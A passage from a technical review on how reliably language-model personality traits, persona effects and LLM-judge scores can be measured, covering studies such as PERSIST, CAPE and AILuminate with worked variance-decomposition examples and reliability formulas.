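*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats differences between versions as error. Its framework, PERSIST, covers over 2 million answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models took the 44-statement Big Five Inventory and the 27-statement Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, each model answered the statements in 250 random orders, one after another in a single conversation. The temperature was 0, so only the order varied.

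The standard deviation of the answers to each statement across the 250 runs fell as models grew, but it was above 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with over 400 billion parameters.

A trait score would usually vary less than this, because each trait score in the Big Five Inventory is the average of about nine answers. If reordering moved the nine answers independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per statement would become 0.1 for the trait (0.3/√9). If it moved all nine in the same direction, the standard deviation would stay at 0.3. However, the improvement with size may partly reflect where larger models' answers fall on the scale. Larger models described themselves in more extreme and socially desirable terms, and Tosato and colleagues point out that answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

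Persona prompts strongly affected the average scores. Two personas based on psychiatric diagnoses, antisocial personality and schizophrenia, lowered the scores on desirable traits and raised those on undesirable ones. Models gave steadier answers as a Buddhist monk or a teacher than as an ordinary assistant, and less steady ones with the schizophrenia persona. The antisocial persona had no clear effect on steadiness, so only one of the two personas supports the paper's claim that misaligned personas are more variable. Disorganised thinking is also a symptom of schizophrenia, so a model might give inconsistent answers because it played that role well.

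The team also wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. In 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing made the answers no more variable than reordering did, but in the four larger models it made them more variable. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. The reported significance level for the four larger models is below 0.001, which a signed-rank test can't reach with four observations. The observations must therefore have been something more numerous than models, such as statements, so another large model might behave differently.

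Tosato and colleagues reworded statements that hardly apply to a machine, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, even though many of the models then assigned higher probability to the answers they chose.

### Answer order and the influence of earlier answers

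Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the effect of question order, but not of the other wording. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared the two settings with a 120-statement questionnaire and seven models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. They gave each test three times, changing one feature each time. The answer options, for example, appeared in the usual order, in reverse and scrambled. The table shows the percentage of statements with the same score all three times, first with a fresh conversation for each statement and then with one continuous conversation:

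| Model | Answer order changed | Instruction changed | Statements paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 72 → 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 | 54 → 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 → 41 | 46 → 66 | 58 → 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 → 43 | 26 → 33 | 28 → 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 | 55 → 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 | 47 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 63 |

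In all seven models, changing the instruction in fresh conversations altered more answers than paraphrasing the statements. Reordering the options also altered more answers than paraphrasing in six models, and tied with it in the seventh. When the options were reordered, GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same statement differed by an average of 0.99 points on the five-point scale. However, requiring three identical answers is a strict standard, and some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. Even when nothing changed, the two GPT models gave three identical answers to only about 85% of statements.

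A continuous conversation usually raised agreement, partly because models follow their own earlier answers. Normally, the models chose the middle option for only two or three of the 120 statements. Sandhan and colleagues then falsified the conversation to show the model choosing that option every time. The GPT models then chose it for 30 to 35 statements, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them. A model that copies its earlier answers will look consistent, but its score may depend heavily on the first few.

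The continuous conversation also changed the scores, most of all for the two GPT models. A researcher could therefore get two different but fairly repeatable personality profiles for GPT-4 Turbo.

CAPE also contains some of the best evidence for stability. It compared random question order with questions grouped by trait and questions rotating through the traits. Both GPT models kept nearly the same profile in all three orders, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably. This is compatible with PERSIST, because CAPE compared trait scores, which average 24 statements each, while PERSIST measured individual answers, which can change a good deal without moving the average much. The main PERSIST experiment also did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

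### Comparing the persona with the wording

Schwager and colleagues measured the effects of persona and wording on a common scale, which neither study above does, for 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They crossed five personas from a public dataset with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the statement and the option symbols, giving 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for every statement. Steering research lacks a fully crossed design like this.

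A model's response to each prompt is a set of five probabilities, one for each answer. To compare two responses, the team used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one response into the other. For five ordered options it is:

*W*(*P*, *Q*) = |*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + |*F*₃ − *G*₃| + |*F*₄ − *G*₄|

Here *F*ₖ and *G*ₖ are the two responses' total probabilities for option *k* or lower. If one response is split evenly between options 2 and 3 and the other is entirely on 3, the distance is 0.5.

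On the Big Five Inventory, two prompts that differed only in wording gave responses 0.50 to 1.05 points apart on average, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the statement. This agrees with the CAPE results, although the two studies used different models and methods.

To calculate how much each component explains, Schwager and colleagues start with the total variation, which is the sum of all squared distances between pairs of prompts, divided by the number of prompts. They then calculate the variation that remains among prompts with the same instruction, for example. The proportional reduction is the instruction's *R*². With ordinary numbers in place of distributions, this would be the usual division of a variance. Their summary figure combines the four components that should not matter:

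artifact share = (sum of their four *R*²) / (sum of their four *R*² + *R*² of the persona)

This share exceeded 50% for most models and most statements. Larger models generally responded more to the persona, but the share remained above 50% for some statements even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the share for the median statement was 80% to 100% in most models.

The artifact share compares the sum of four components with the persona alone. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each of the other components explained 5%, the share would be 50%, even though the persona explained four times as much as any other component. The sum is still useful to a researcher who has to decide on all four at once.

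The artifact share includes only main effects, which is a greater problem for anyone comparing personas. If Roman numerals raised every persona's agreement by half a point, the share would rise, but the personas would keep their order. An interaction, in which Roman numerals affect one persona more than another, would distort the comparison, but the share doesn't include it.

Interactions among the five components are probably important. Schwager and colleagues report that the five main effects leave large parts of the variation unexplained. They read the probabilities directly from the model, so the rest can't be sampling noise and must come from interactions. Their design would allow a separate estimate of the interactions that involve the persona, which would show how well persona comparisons hold when the prompt is reworded.

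The choice of personas also limits the result. One is Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys photography and yoga and puts off her financial reviews. This gives a model little information about whether she "starts quarrels with others", one of the questionnaire's statements. A prompt that described her as extremely quarrelsome would presumably account for more of the variation, which would lower the artifact share even if wording had as much effect as before.

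Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. In one version, Antonia's habit of postponing financial reviews becomes "financial struggles", and one instruction gives the example of liking to spend time with others, which might affect answers about extraversion. But rewording the persona had some of the smallest effects, so doubtful persona paraphrases can't account for the main result.

A small effect of wording isn't always a good sign. Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to rewordings of the persona, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process the persona at all. They suggest that instruction tuning may make models attend to the required format at the expense of the persona. Serapio-García and colleagues found more reliable scores in instruction-tuned models. This is compatible with that suggestion, because instruction tuning could make a model's answers more consistent with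 each other under each prompt while also making them more sensitive to the instructions.

### Personas that behave differently in different situations

A situational judgment test presents a problem and has the respondent say what they would do, rather than describe themselves in general as in a questionnaire. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, wrote such a test for models playing police officers. In one scenario, an officer finds a shop door pried open and knows backup is several minutes away. Each of the six possible responses represents one trait in HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. The honesty-humility response is to wait, as the rules require, and the extraversion response is to approach and call out loudly.

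The team collected five answers for each of 150,000 pairs of persona and scenario and kept the most common answer for each pair. They divided the variance as follows:

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.090 | 3.75% |
| Scenario | 0.936 | 38.93% |
| Remainder | 1.378 | 57.32% |

It would be easy to conclude that personas hardly matter. However, the persona component measures only whether a persona's average over all the scenarios differs from the averages of other personas. Suppose that two officers face two situations, and a score from 1 to 5 shows how forcefully each one intervenes:

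| | Armed suspect | Dishonest colleague | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reformer | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The officers all have the same mean, and so do the situations, so the persona and scenario components are both zero. Yet anyone who knows both the officer and the situation can predict the response exactly, because all the variation is in the interaction between persona and scenario.

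With only one answer per pair, the remainder combines this interaction with noise, as in the OLMo-3 decomposition. The 57% could be mostly personas responding to situations in their own ways, mostly noise, or anything in between. Yost and colleagues acknowledge that it probably contains interactions, and they describe the persona component as a lower bound on personas' influence.

They also argue that the remainder isn't mostly noise, because only 5.3% of pairs had a tie for the most common answer. This is weak evidence, because five answers split between two options can never tie, even if the model picks each answer at random. The five original answers would show how much of the remainder is noise, since the variation within each pair is noise and could be subtracted.

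The percentages may also depend on an arbitrary numbering of the six responses. The responses are categories with no natural order, but calculating a variance requires numbers. In another analysis, the team numbered them from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order of trait. If they did the same here, switching from agreeableness to openness counts as a change of 5 points, while switching from agreeableness to conscientiousness counts as only 1. Another numbering would give different percentages.

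Even if we take the components at face value, a small share for one answer can still give a dependable average. If every persona faces the same *n* scenarios, the generalizability coefficient for comparing their averages is:

Eρ² = 0.090 / (0.090 + 1.378/*n*)

This is only .06 for one scenario, but it reaches .80 with 62 scenarios and .97 with 500.

When Yost and colleagues repeated the test, agreement between runs ranged from .87 for honesty-humility to .99 for agreeableness. The repeated runs used the same scenarios, so they show that sampling noise has little effect on the trait scores, but not whether new scenarios or a reworded persona would change them.

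### Reading the trait from activations

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) tried to avoid much of the sensitivity to the prompt template by measuring a trait inside the model. Their method, PVNI, uses a persona vector to measure the trait rather than to steer the model.

They prompt the model to show a trait, to show its opposite, and to answer neutrally. A judge scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100, giving the averages *s*₊ and *s*₋. The team also records the average activations in all three conditions, *h*₊, *h*₋ and *h*₀. They then calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the line from the opposite to the trait:

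*c* = (*h*₀ − *h*₋) · (*h*₊ − *h*₋) / |*h*₊ − *h*₋|²

score = *s*₋ + *c*(*s*₊ − *s*₋)

In a toy model with two numbers, let *h*₋ be (0, 0), *h*₊ be (4, 0) and *h*₀ be (3, 2). Then *c* is 12/16, or 0.75. If the judge's averages are 10 and 90, the model's score is 70.

The team compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with a judge's scores for open-ended answers, using ten variants of the prompts for each method. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait in the two models below, although its lead over judged answers was sometimes tiny. The results for extraversion show both its strength and a remaining problem (each figure is a mean and standard deviation across the ten variants):

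| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-statement questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-statement questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Open-ended answers with a judge | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

A low standard deviation alone proves little, since a method that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. PVNI also distinguishes these models. Its scores for them differ by 8.1 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores is √(2.5² + 1.3²), or 2.8. With the 120-statement questionnaire, the difference is 7.3 points and its standard deviation is 14.6, so different wording could easily reverse the models' order.

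However, Qwen's extraversion score ranges from 43 to 67 across the four methods, and Qwen scores higher than Llama on the judged answers but lower on the other three methods. PVNI's small standard deviation measures only how much its own scores vary between prompts, so it can't show which method is right. Ma and colleagues did not test whether any of the scores predicts behaviour.

The comparison with questionnaires is also uneven, because the questionnaire variants reword the same statements, while the PVNI variants use different questions about the same trait. Comparing PVNI with the judged answers is fairer, since both used the same kinds of variant. PVNI still depends on extraction templates and a judge. Ten variants of a single recipe are a mild test, given how much extraction templates changed the direction of Braun's vectors.

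### What the scores predict

Repeatability limits how well a score can predict anything. If two measures would correlate at ρ without any error, and their reliabilities are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

observed correlation = ρ × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

A questionnaire with a reliability of .36 can't be expected to correlate above .6 with behaviour, even if the behaviour measure is perfect. Even a reliability near 1 doesn't ensure that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, because the true correlation between the two may be zero.

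Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas built from trait adjectives, at nine levels of intensity, also changed how models wrote social media posts. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites their work as evidence that self-reported traits can predict performance on later tasks. But both tasks used the same persona prompt. If an instruction to be extremely outgoing changes both the questionnaire answers and the posts, the two sets of scores will correlate across prompts, even if the questionnaire adds no information beyond the prompt. Personas also show fairly easily in written posts, whereas the trait-based steering vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues changed questionnaire answers but not choices in games.

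Yost and colleagues compared questionnaires with situational judgment tests as predictors. Across 500 personas, agreeableness on the situational test had a rank correlation of .70 with performance on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, versus .51 for agreeableness on a HEXACO questionnaire. Choices in scenarios therefore seem to predict performance better than questionnaire answers do, at least when the outcome is another test.

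The questionnaire and situational scores agreed only modestly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between a trait's two scores ranged from −.12 for honesty-humility to .50 for extraversion. Personas that scored higher on honesty-humility in the questionnaire were therefore no more likely to choose the honest and humble action. Poor repeatability is unlikely to explain this if the situational scores were as repeatable as in the team's other tests, where repeatability for honesty-humility was .87.

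In CAPE, Sandhan and colleagues measured both consistency and accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 32 fictional characters and compared its questionnaire scores with human ratings of the same characters. Using one continuous conversation instead of fresh ones raised the proportion of identical answers across three runs from 35% to 51%. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.94 to 6.45, while random answers gave an error of 8.21.

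## Studies that change the judge

Most steering experiments, unlike questionnaires, depend on a judge, and several teams have used more than one judge to score the same answers. The judges often disagree about individual answers, but they mostly agree about which trait or method has the largest effect when the effects differ enough in size.

### Steered answers scored by three judges

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) propose a steering method and examine the judges that researchers use to compare such methods. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the output of seven existing methods on Gemma 2 2B. Each method pushed the model towards a concept while it answered an unrelated question. In one case, the model had to work scientific language into advice on clothes drawers.

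The table gives two measures of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The intraclass correlation used here ignores any constant difference in how harshly the judges score.

| Steering method | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (trains small additions to the model) | .83 | .85 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | .77 | .81 |
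| LAT (a statistical estimate of the direction) | .71 | .72 |
| Difference of means | .71 | .71 |
| Prompting | .65 | .79 |
| Principal component | .54 | .56 |
| DPO (trains on preferred and rejected answers) | .33 | .51 |
| All methods pooled | .81 | .81 |

The pooled alpha of .81 is higher than the alpha for every method except LoRA. Pooling adds the differences between methods to the spread of scores, and judges can easily agree that a method that works beats one that doesn't. The pooled alpha is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges agree on two answers from the same method. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO's answers express the concept more subtly, which would make them harder to score.

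Unlike this intraclass correlation, alpha falls when one judge is more lenient than the others. The two measures differ most for DPO and prompting, the same two methods on which the team reports that one judge was lenient. They describe the differences between judges as largely a matter of scale, but part of the difference is an interaction between judges and methods, because a judge that is more lenient on two methods than on the other five raises those two in the ranking. The interaction was too small to matter much here, since the ranking of methods stayed stable across judges.

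The team also decomposed the variance on a second task, open-ended text continuation. Most of the variance came from differences between concepts, and less came from the model and the judge. The team reported no percentages and no separate figure for the interaction between judges and methods, so other researchers can't use the result to plan a study.

Feng and colleagues published enough detail for a rough decomposition. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the same steered answers for ten personality traits. These are the steering effects at a strength of 1 for five of the traits, on the 0–100 scale:

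| Trait | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 81.0 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Outgoing | 39.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Inventive | 25.1 | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| Compassionate | 5.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Self-interested | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

Across all ten traits, the variance component is about 603 for traits, zero for judges, and about 1 for the residual. A single judge would therefore rank the traits with a generalizability coefficient above .99.

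This coefficient is so high mainly because the effects range from almost nothing to 81 points. The disagreement between judges implies a minimum detectable difference of about 2.8 points, and some traits' effects differ by less than that. Claude's scores gave a larger effect for "self-interested" than for "compassionate", while the other two judges' scores gave the reverse. All three judges used the same rubric, so the comparison can't show how a different rubric would have changed the results.

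The same team had three human experts rate 200 answers on a five-point scale. Ratings from GPT-4.1-mini and Claude each had an average correlation of .91 with the experts' mean rating. The answers for each trait came from four steering strengths, from suppressing the trait to exaggerating it, and this wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

### Nine methods with smaller effects

Judges matter more when the effects are small, as they are in Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. The team steered Llama 3.2 3B to emphasise one of four values in its answers about climate change: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. A judge saw the steered and the unsteered answer side by side and chose the one that put more emphasis on a named value. The score is:

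net effect = win rate on the intended value − mean win rate on the other three values

If a judge simply likes steered answers, both terms rise equally and the net effect stays the same.

The four steering vectors overlap, so pushing towards one value also pushes towards the others. Pan and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the strengths of all four vectors until the overlap cancels. They used DeepSeek as the main judge and then had GPT-4o judge all nine methods again on 50 questions. The table shows the net effects in percentage points:

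| Source of the vectors | Corrected for overlap | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Difference of means | No | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Principal component | Yes | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Principal component | No | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Single contrast pair | Yes | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Single contrast pair | No | −1.7 | 3.7 |
| Classifier | Yes | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Classifier | No | 1.5 | 8.1 |
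| A separate layer for each value | – | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Both judges put the corrected difference of means far ahead. The uncorrected classifier vectors, however, come eighth with DeepSeek and second with GPT-4o.

In a decomposition like the one for the OLMo-3 experiment, methods account for about 77% of the variance, judges for 5% and the remainder for 18%. The coefficient for ranking methods with one judge is .81, but it drops to .34 without the winning method. So the two judges agree on the winner but hardly agree on the order of the other eight methods.

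More questions might bring the judges closer together. They agreed on 59% of single comparisons, where the verdict could be the steered answer, the unsteered answer or a tie. Cohen's kappa was .39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each net effect combines 200 comparisons on the intended value with 600 on the others. If the disagreements were independent and favoured no method, the gap between the judges' net effects would have a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points from those disagreements alone. The actual figure is 2.7. Nearly all the disagreement about methods could therefore be noise from single comparisons rather than a lasting preference for one method over another.

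The main conclusion also held with two more judges. With DeepSeek as the judge, the correction raised the net effect of the difference-of-means vectors by 8.1 points on all 200 questions. The increase was 9.5 points on the same questions with Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts the team read from its token probabilities, and 7.4 points on half of them with GPT-5-mini.

The correction helped according to both the human annotators and DeepSeek, but they may have been responding to different things in the text. The annotators judged 240 of the comparisons, and their majority verdicts matched DeepSeek's with a kappa of .51. The team left out one annotator whose labels matched neither the other annotators' nor DeepSeek's, which probably raised this figure. By DeepSeek's verdicts, the correction hardly changed the win rate on the intended value (55.2% to 56.8%) and helped mainly by lowering wins on the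 other values from 49.4% to 42.9%. The annotators chose the steered answer more often on the intended value (33% against 15%) and about equally often on the others. The two sets of rates are only roughly comparable because they treat ties differently.

### Which disagreements cancel

Judges can disagree about many answers and still support the same conclusion, because some kinds of disagreement disappear in a comparison. In this invented example, four judges score the same answers from an unsteered model and from the same model steered with vector P or vector Q:

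| Judge | Unsteered | With P | With Q | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| B (10 points harsher than A) | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C (uses half the range) | 10 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| D (marks down P's style) | 20 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 30 |

Subtracting the unsteered score removes the effect of judge B's harshness. Judge C keeps P ahead of Q but halves both effects, so readers couldn't compare their size with that of an effect measured by judge A. Judge D reverses the order, and asking more questions wouldn't change that. This reversal is the interaction σ²(*oj*) in the steering model, with vectors as the objects of measurement.

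Judges can also disagree about particular answers without favouring either vector overall, and these disagreements average out over many questions. The results from Pan and colleagues fit this pattern. Kappa for agreement on single answers was only .39, but both judges gave the leading method almost the same net effect.

A judge's harshness doesn't always cancel out. If researchers build a vector from trait answers that score above 50 and opposite answers that score below 50, a harsher judge changes the vector itself, because fewer trait answers and more opposite answers meet the cutoffs.

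### Repeated scores from one judge

Even a single judge can give the same answer different scores. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, took 30 answers from a series that a model had rewritten to be more or less sycophantic. Ten were strongly anti-sycophantic, ten neutral and ten extremely sycophantic. A judge scored each answer five times at each of three temperatures:

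| Judge's temperature | Average standard deviation per answer | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | .88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | .89 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | .88 |

The noise grew about fifteenfold, but the judge ordered the answers equally well. However, the test was easy because the three levels were very far apart and the correlation uses the mean of five scores, which has less than half the noise of a single score. A study that scores each answer once at a temperature of 1 would order them somewhat less accurately, especially if the steering effect is small.

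Researchers can also miss this noise altogether. Anand asked every judge for three scores per answer and at first found no variation, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the first response and was sending back copies of it. This affected 99.8% of the repeated scores, and Anand noticed only because each response carried an identifier. Some reasoning models in the same study returned empty responses because their token limit allowed for a score but not for the reasoning before it. As a result, one judge contributed nothing, although it was still listed in the design.

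### The limit with one judge, measured

Relying on a single judge limits reliability, and adding questions can't raise that limit. Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure this limit for chat benchmarks. Nine judges scored at least 42 systems on four sets of questions, always using the same rubric and 0-to-5 scale. Three sets came from public benchmarks, and Anand built the fourth by keeping questions on which the systems' scores differed most.

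| Question set | Limit with one judge | 95% interval | Judges needed to reach .80 with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .46–.72 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .55–.80 | 7 |
| Anand's selected set | .746 | .65–.81 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .69–.86 | 2 |

A limit of .600 means that the variance from individual judges' reactions to particular systems is two-thirds as large as the variance between the systems. For Arena-Hard the ratio is about a quarter, and the interval leaves a fair chance that the true limit is above .80.

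These limits depend heavily on which judges are considered acceptable. The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind many published papers used, and a duplicate of one judge accessed through another provider. With only the six current models, the limit rises to .798 for MT-Bench and to between .829 and .929 for the other sets. MT-Bench would still need five judges to reach .80. A researcher who would never use the weak judge can fairly quote the higher limits, but should name the judges they apply to.

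The judge's instructions also matter a lot. Anand scored the same MT-Bench prompts with MT-Bench's own template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and includes reference answers. The systems' share of the variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for .80 fell from 18 to 3. The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

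A panel of similar judges may look more reliable than it is. Anand repeated the design with five open-weight models and, after adjusting for how each used the scale, found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Mixing families gives a fairer measure of disagreement, but it didn't reduce the number of judges required.

Close competitors are also harder to rank. When Anand limited the comparison to ten current frontier models, each with three prompt set-ups, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets. Pan and colleagues' nine methods are similarly hard to rank once the winner is removed.

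### Two answers side by side

Anand also had judges choose the better of two answers. The limit with one judge rose to .986 (interval .934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough. The estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the interval's lower end is above every limit from the nine judges' separate scores.

Direct comparison also introduces error, because the order of the answers affects which one wins. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That exceeds the median improvement of about 7 points in the 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. Showing every pair in both orders removes the bias from the average. Choosing the order at random, as Pan and colleagues did, turns the bias into noise that shrinks with more questions. A study that always put the steered answer first would add about 4 points to its win rate from position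 alone.

Pan and colleagues compared answers directly because scoring them separately had barely detected the changes in emphasis. This works well for weak steering but has a drawback for strong steering, because a win rate measures how often an answer wins, not by how much. Feng and colleagues' carelessness vector raised the trait score from 3 without steering to 84 at a strength of 1 and 96 at a strength of 2. Both steered versions would win nearly every comparison with the unsteered model, so their win rates would be almost the same.

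The algebra behind Anand's limits also applies to trait scores, as do the warnings about cached responses and answer order, but the numbers may not carry over. Anand's judges rated general quality, which leaves more room for disagreement than a narrower trait rubric. Subtracting the unsteered score also removes differences in how judges rate the base model. The narrower rubric and the subtraction should both reduce the interaction, and the close agreement among Feng and colleagues' judges is consistent with that. But competing steering methods often differ by only a few points, so a small interaction is enough to reorder them. Nobody seems to have measured σ²(*oj*) for steered traits with a large panel of judges, or tested whether direct comparison raises the limit for those traits as it does for chat quality.

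### Wording, scales and rubrics

Most of these studies used the same instruction for every judge. Pan and colleagues tested three wordings of the instruction on 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the corrected method and one from the uncorrected. DeepSeek chose the corrected answer in 40% of pairs when asked which answer "places MORE emphasis" on the value, in 48% when asked which expresses it more strongly, and in 66% when asked which prioritises it.

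Any two wordings gave the same verdict on only 46% to 60% of the pairs. The team likens this to the 59% agreement between DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but those judges could also declare a tie. Here every final verdict went to one answer or the other, so random guesses would agree about 50% of the time. The verdict under one wording therefore barely predicted the verdict under another on these pairs.

The pairs were hard to judge because the two methods put nearly equal emphasis on the intended value. The team reshuffled the answers for each wording and ran each wording only once, so some of the disagreement may come from position or sampling. Still, the rise from 40% to 66% is more than random flips would usually produce. The team didn't try the three wordings on the full nine-method comparison, so the net effects might be much steadier than these verdicts.

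In a larger study, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 judge designs by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. Each design rated over 500 sentences for sentiment and over 500 for toxicity, and the team compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the average design differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. The choice of model accounted for more of the variation than anything else.

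Some designs did much worse than the average. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points, or about 15 points on a 0–100 scale. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

Subtracting a baseline wouldn't remove this kind of error. Suppose a judge gives harmless sentences a 0 when they deserve −3. On the 1–7 scale, they score 4 instead of 1, while extremely toxic sentences score 7 either way. If steering turned the harmless sentences into extremely toxic ones, the measured effect would be 3 points instead of 6.

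Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges decide whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the answer key came partly from their own majority verdicts, which inflates this figure. They differed far more in the kind of mistake they made than in accuracy. With detailed prompts, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor this share.

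The definition in the rubric can matter more than either the wording or the scale. Bohacek and colleagues asked a judge to score several features of their rewritten answers separately, from 0 to 4, with 25 answers at each level:

| Feature | Most anti-sycophantic | Neutral | One step towards sycophancy | Most sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
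| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| Failing to correct the user's errors | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The most sycophantic answers would score far above the neutral ones under a rubric that defines sycophancy as flattery, but below them under one that defines it as going along with the user's beliefs. Researchers use the word in both senses, so two teams could steer the same model, score the same answers and report opposite effects on "sycophancy". Adding judges from other companies wouldn't expose the problem, because every judge would use the same definition.

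## Variance studies of other language-model tests

Researchers have decomposed the variance in safety ratings, knowledge tests and ratings of school lessons more fully than anyone has for the scores of a steered trait. Their estimates of the share of variance due to the prompt template range from under 1% to about half. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages refer to different quantities and the researchers allowed different kinds of template.

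### Safety ratings

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, tests whether a model's replies cross safety lines in 12 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing took 141 replies from four 2025 models and had three judge models rate each one under five wordings of the judging instruction, with eight repetitions. The templates in this experiment are therefore judge templates. The variance divides as follows:

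| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judges (overall strictness) | 43.8% |
| Replies within a category | 20.8% |
| Replies × judges | 16.7% |
| Wordings × judges | 12.4% |
| Wordings | Under 0.5% |
| Everything else | About 6% |

A wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and the 12.4% measures this interaction, but no wording made the judges much stricter as a group. About 94% of ratings were "safe", so the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline replies. The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%, and their total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

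### What the percentages are shares of

These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's mean score, not of the variance between single ratings. As in the earlier formula for a single-trait study, Messing divides each component by the number of conditions averaged over. For an interaction, the divisor is the product of the numbers of conditions in its facets.

Each share is one of these terms divided by the total, so it depends on both the size of the component and the size of the study. For example, repeated ratings of the same reply varied widely, but this noise contributes under 0.5% of the total because it is averaged over all replies, wordings, judges and repetitions.

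The shares would be very different for a typical study with one judge and one wording. They appear to describe the full design of three judges and five wordings, since they roughly reproduce Messing's projections for smaller designs. If so, and if the full design's variance is set to 100, the judge term rises from 43.8 to 131 in a study with one judge and one wording. The interaction between wordings and judges rises from 12.4 to 186, because it is no longer averaged over three judges and five wordings. It would then be the largest term, at around 40% of the variance, though that figure is rough because it rests on only five wordings and three judges. So wording can contribute under 0.5% on its own while the particular pairing of a wording with a judge is the main source of error in such a study.

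Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much and reduces the error by only a further 5%.

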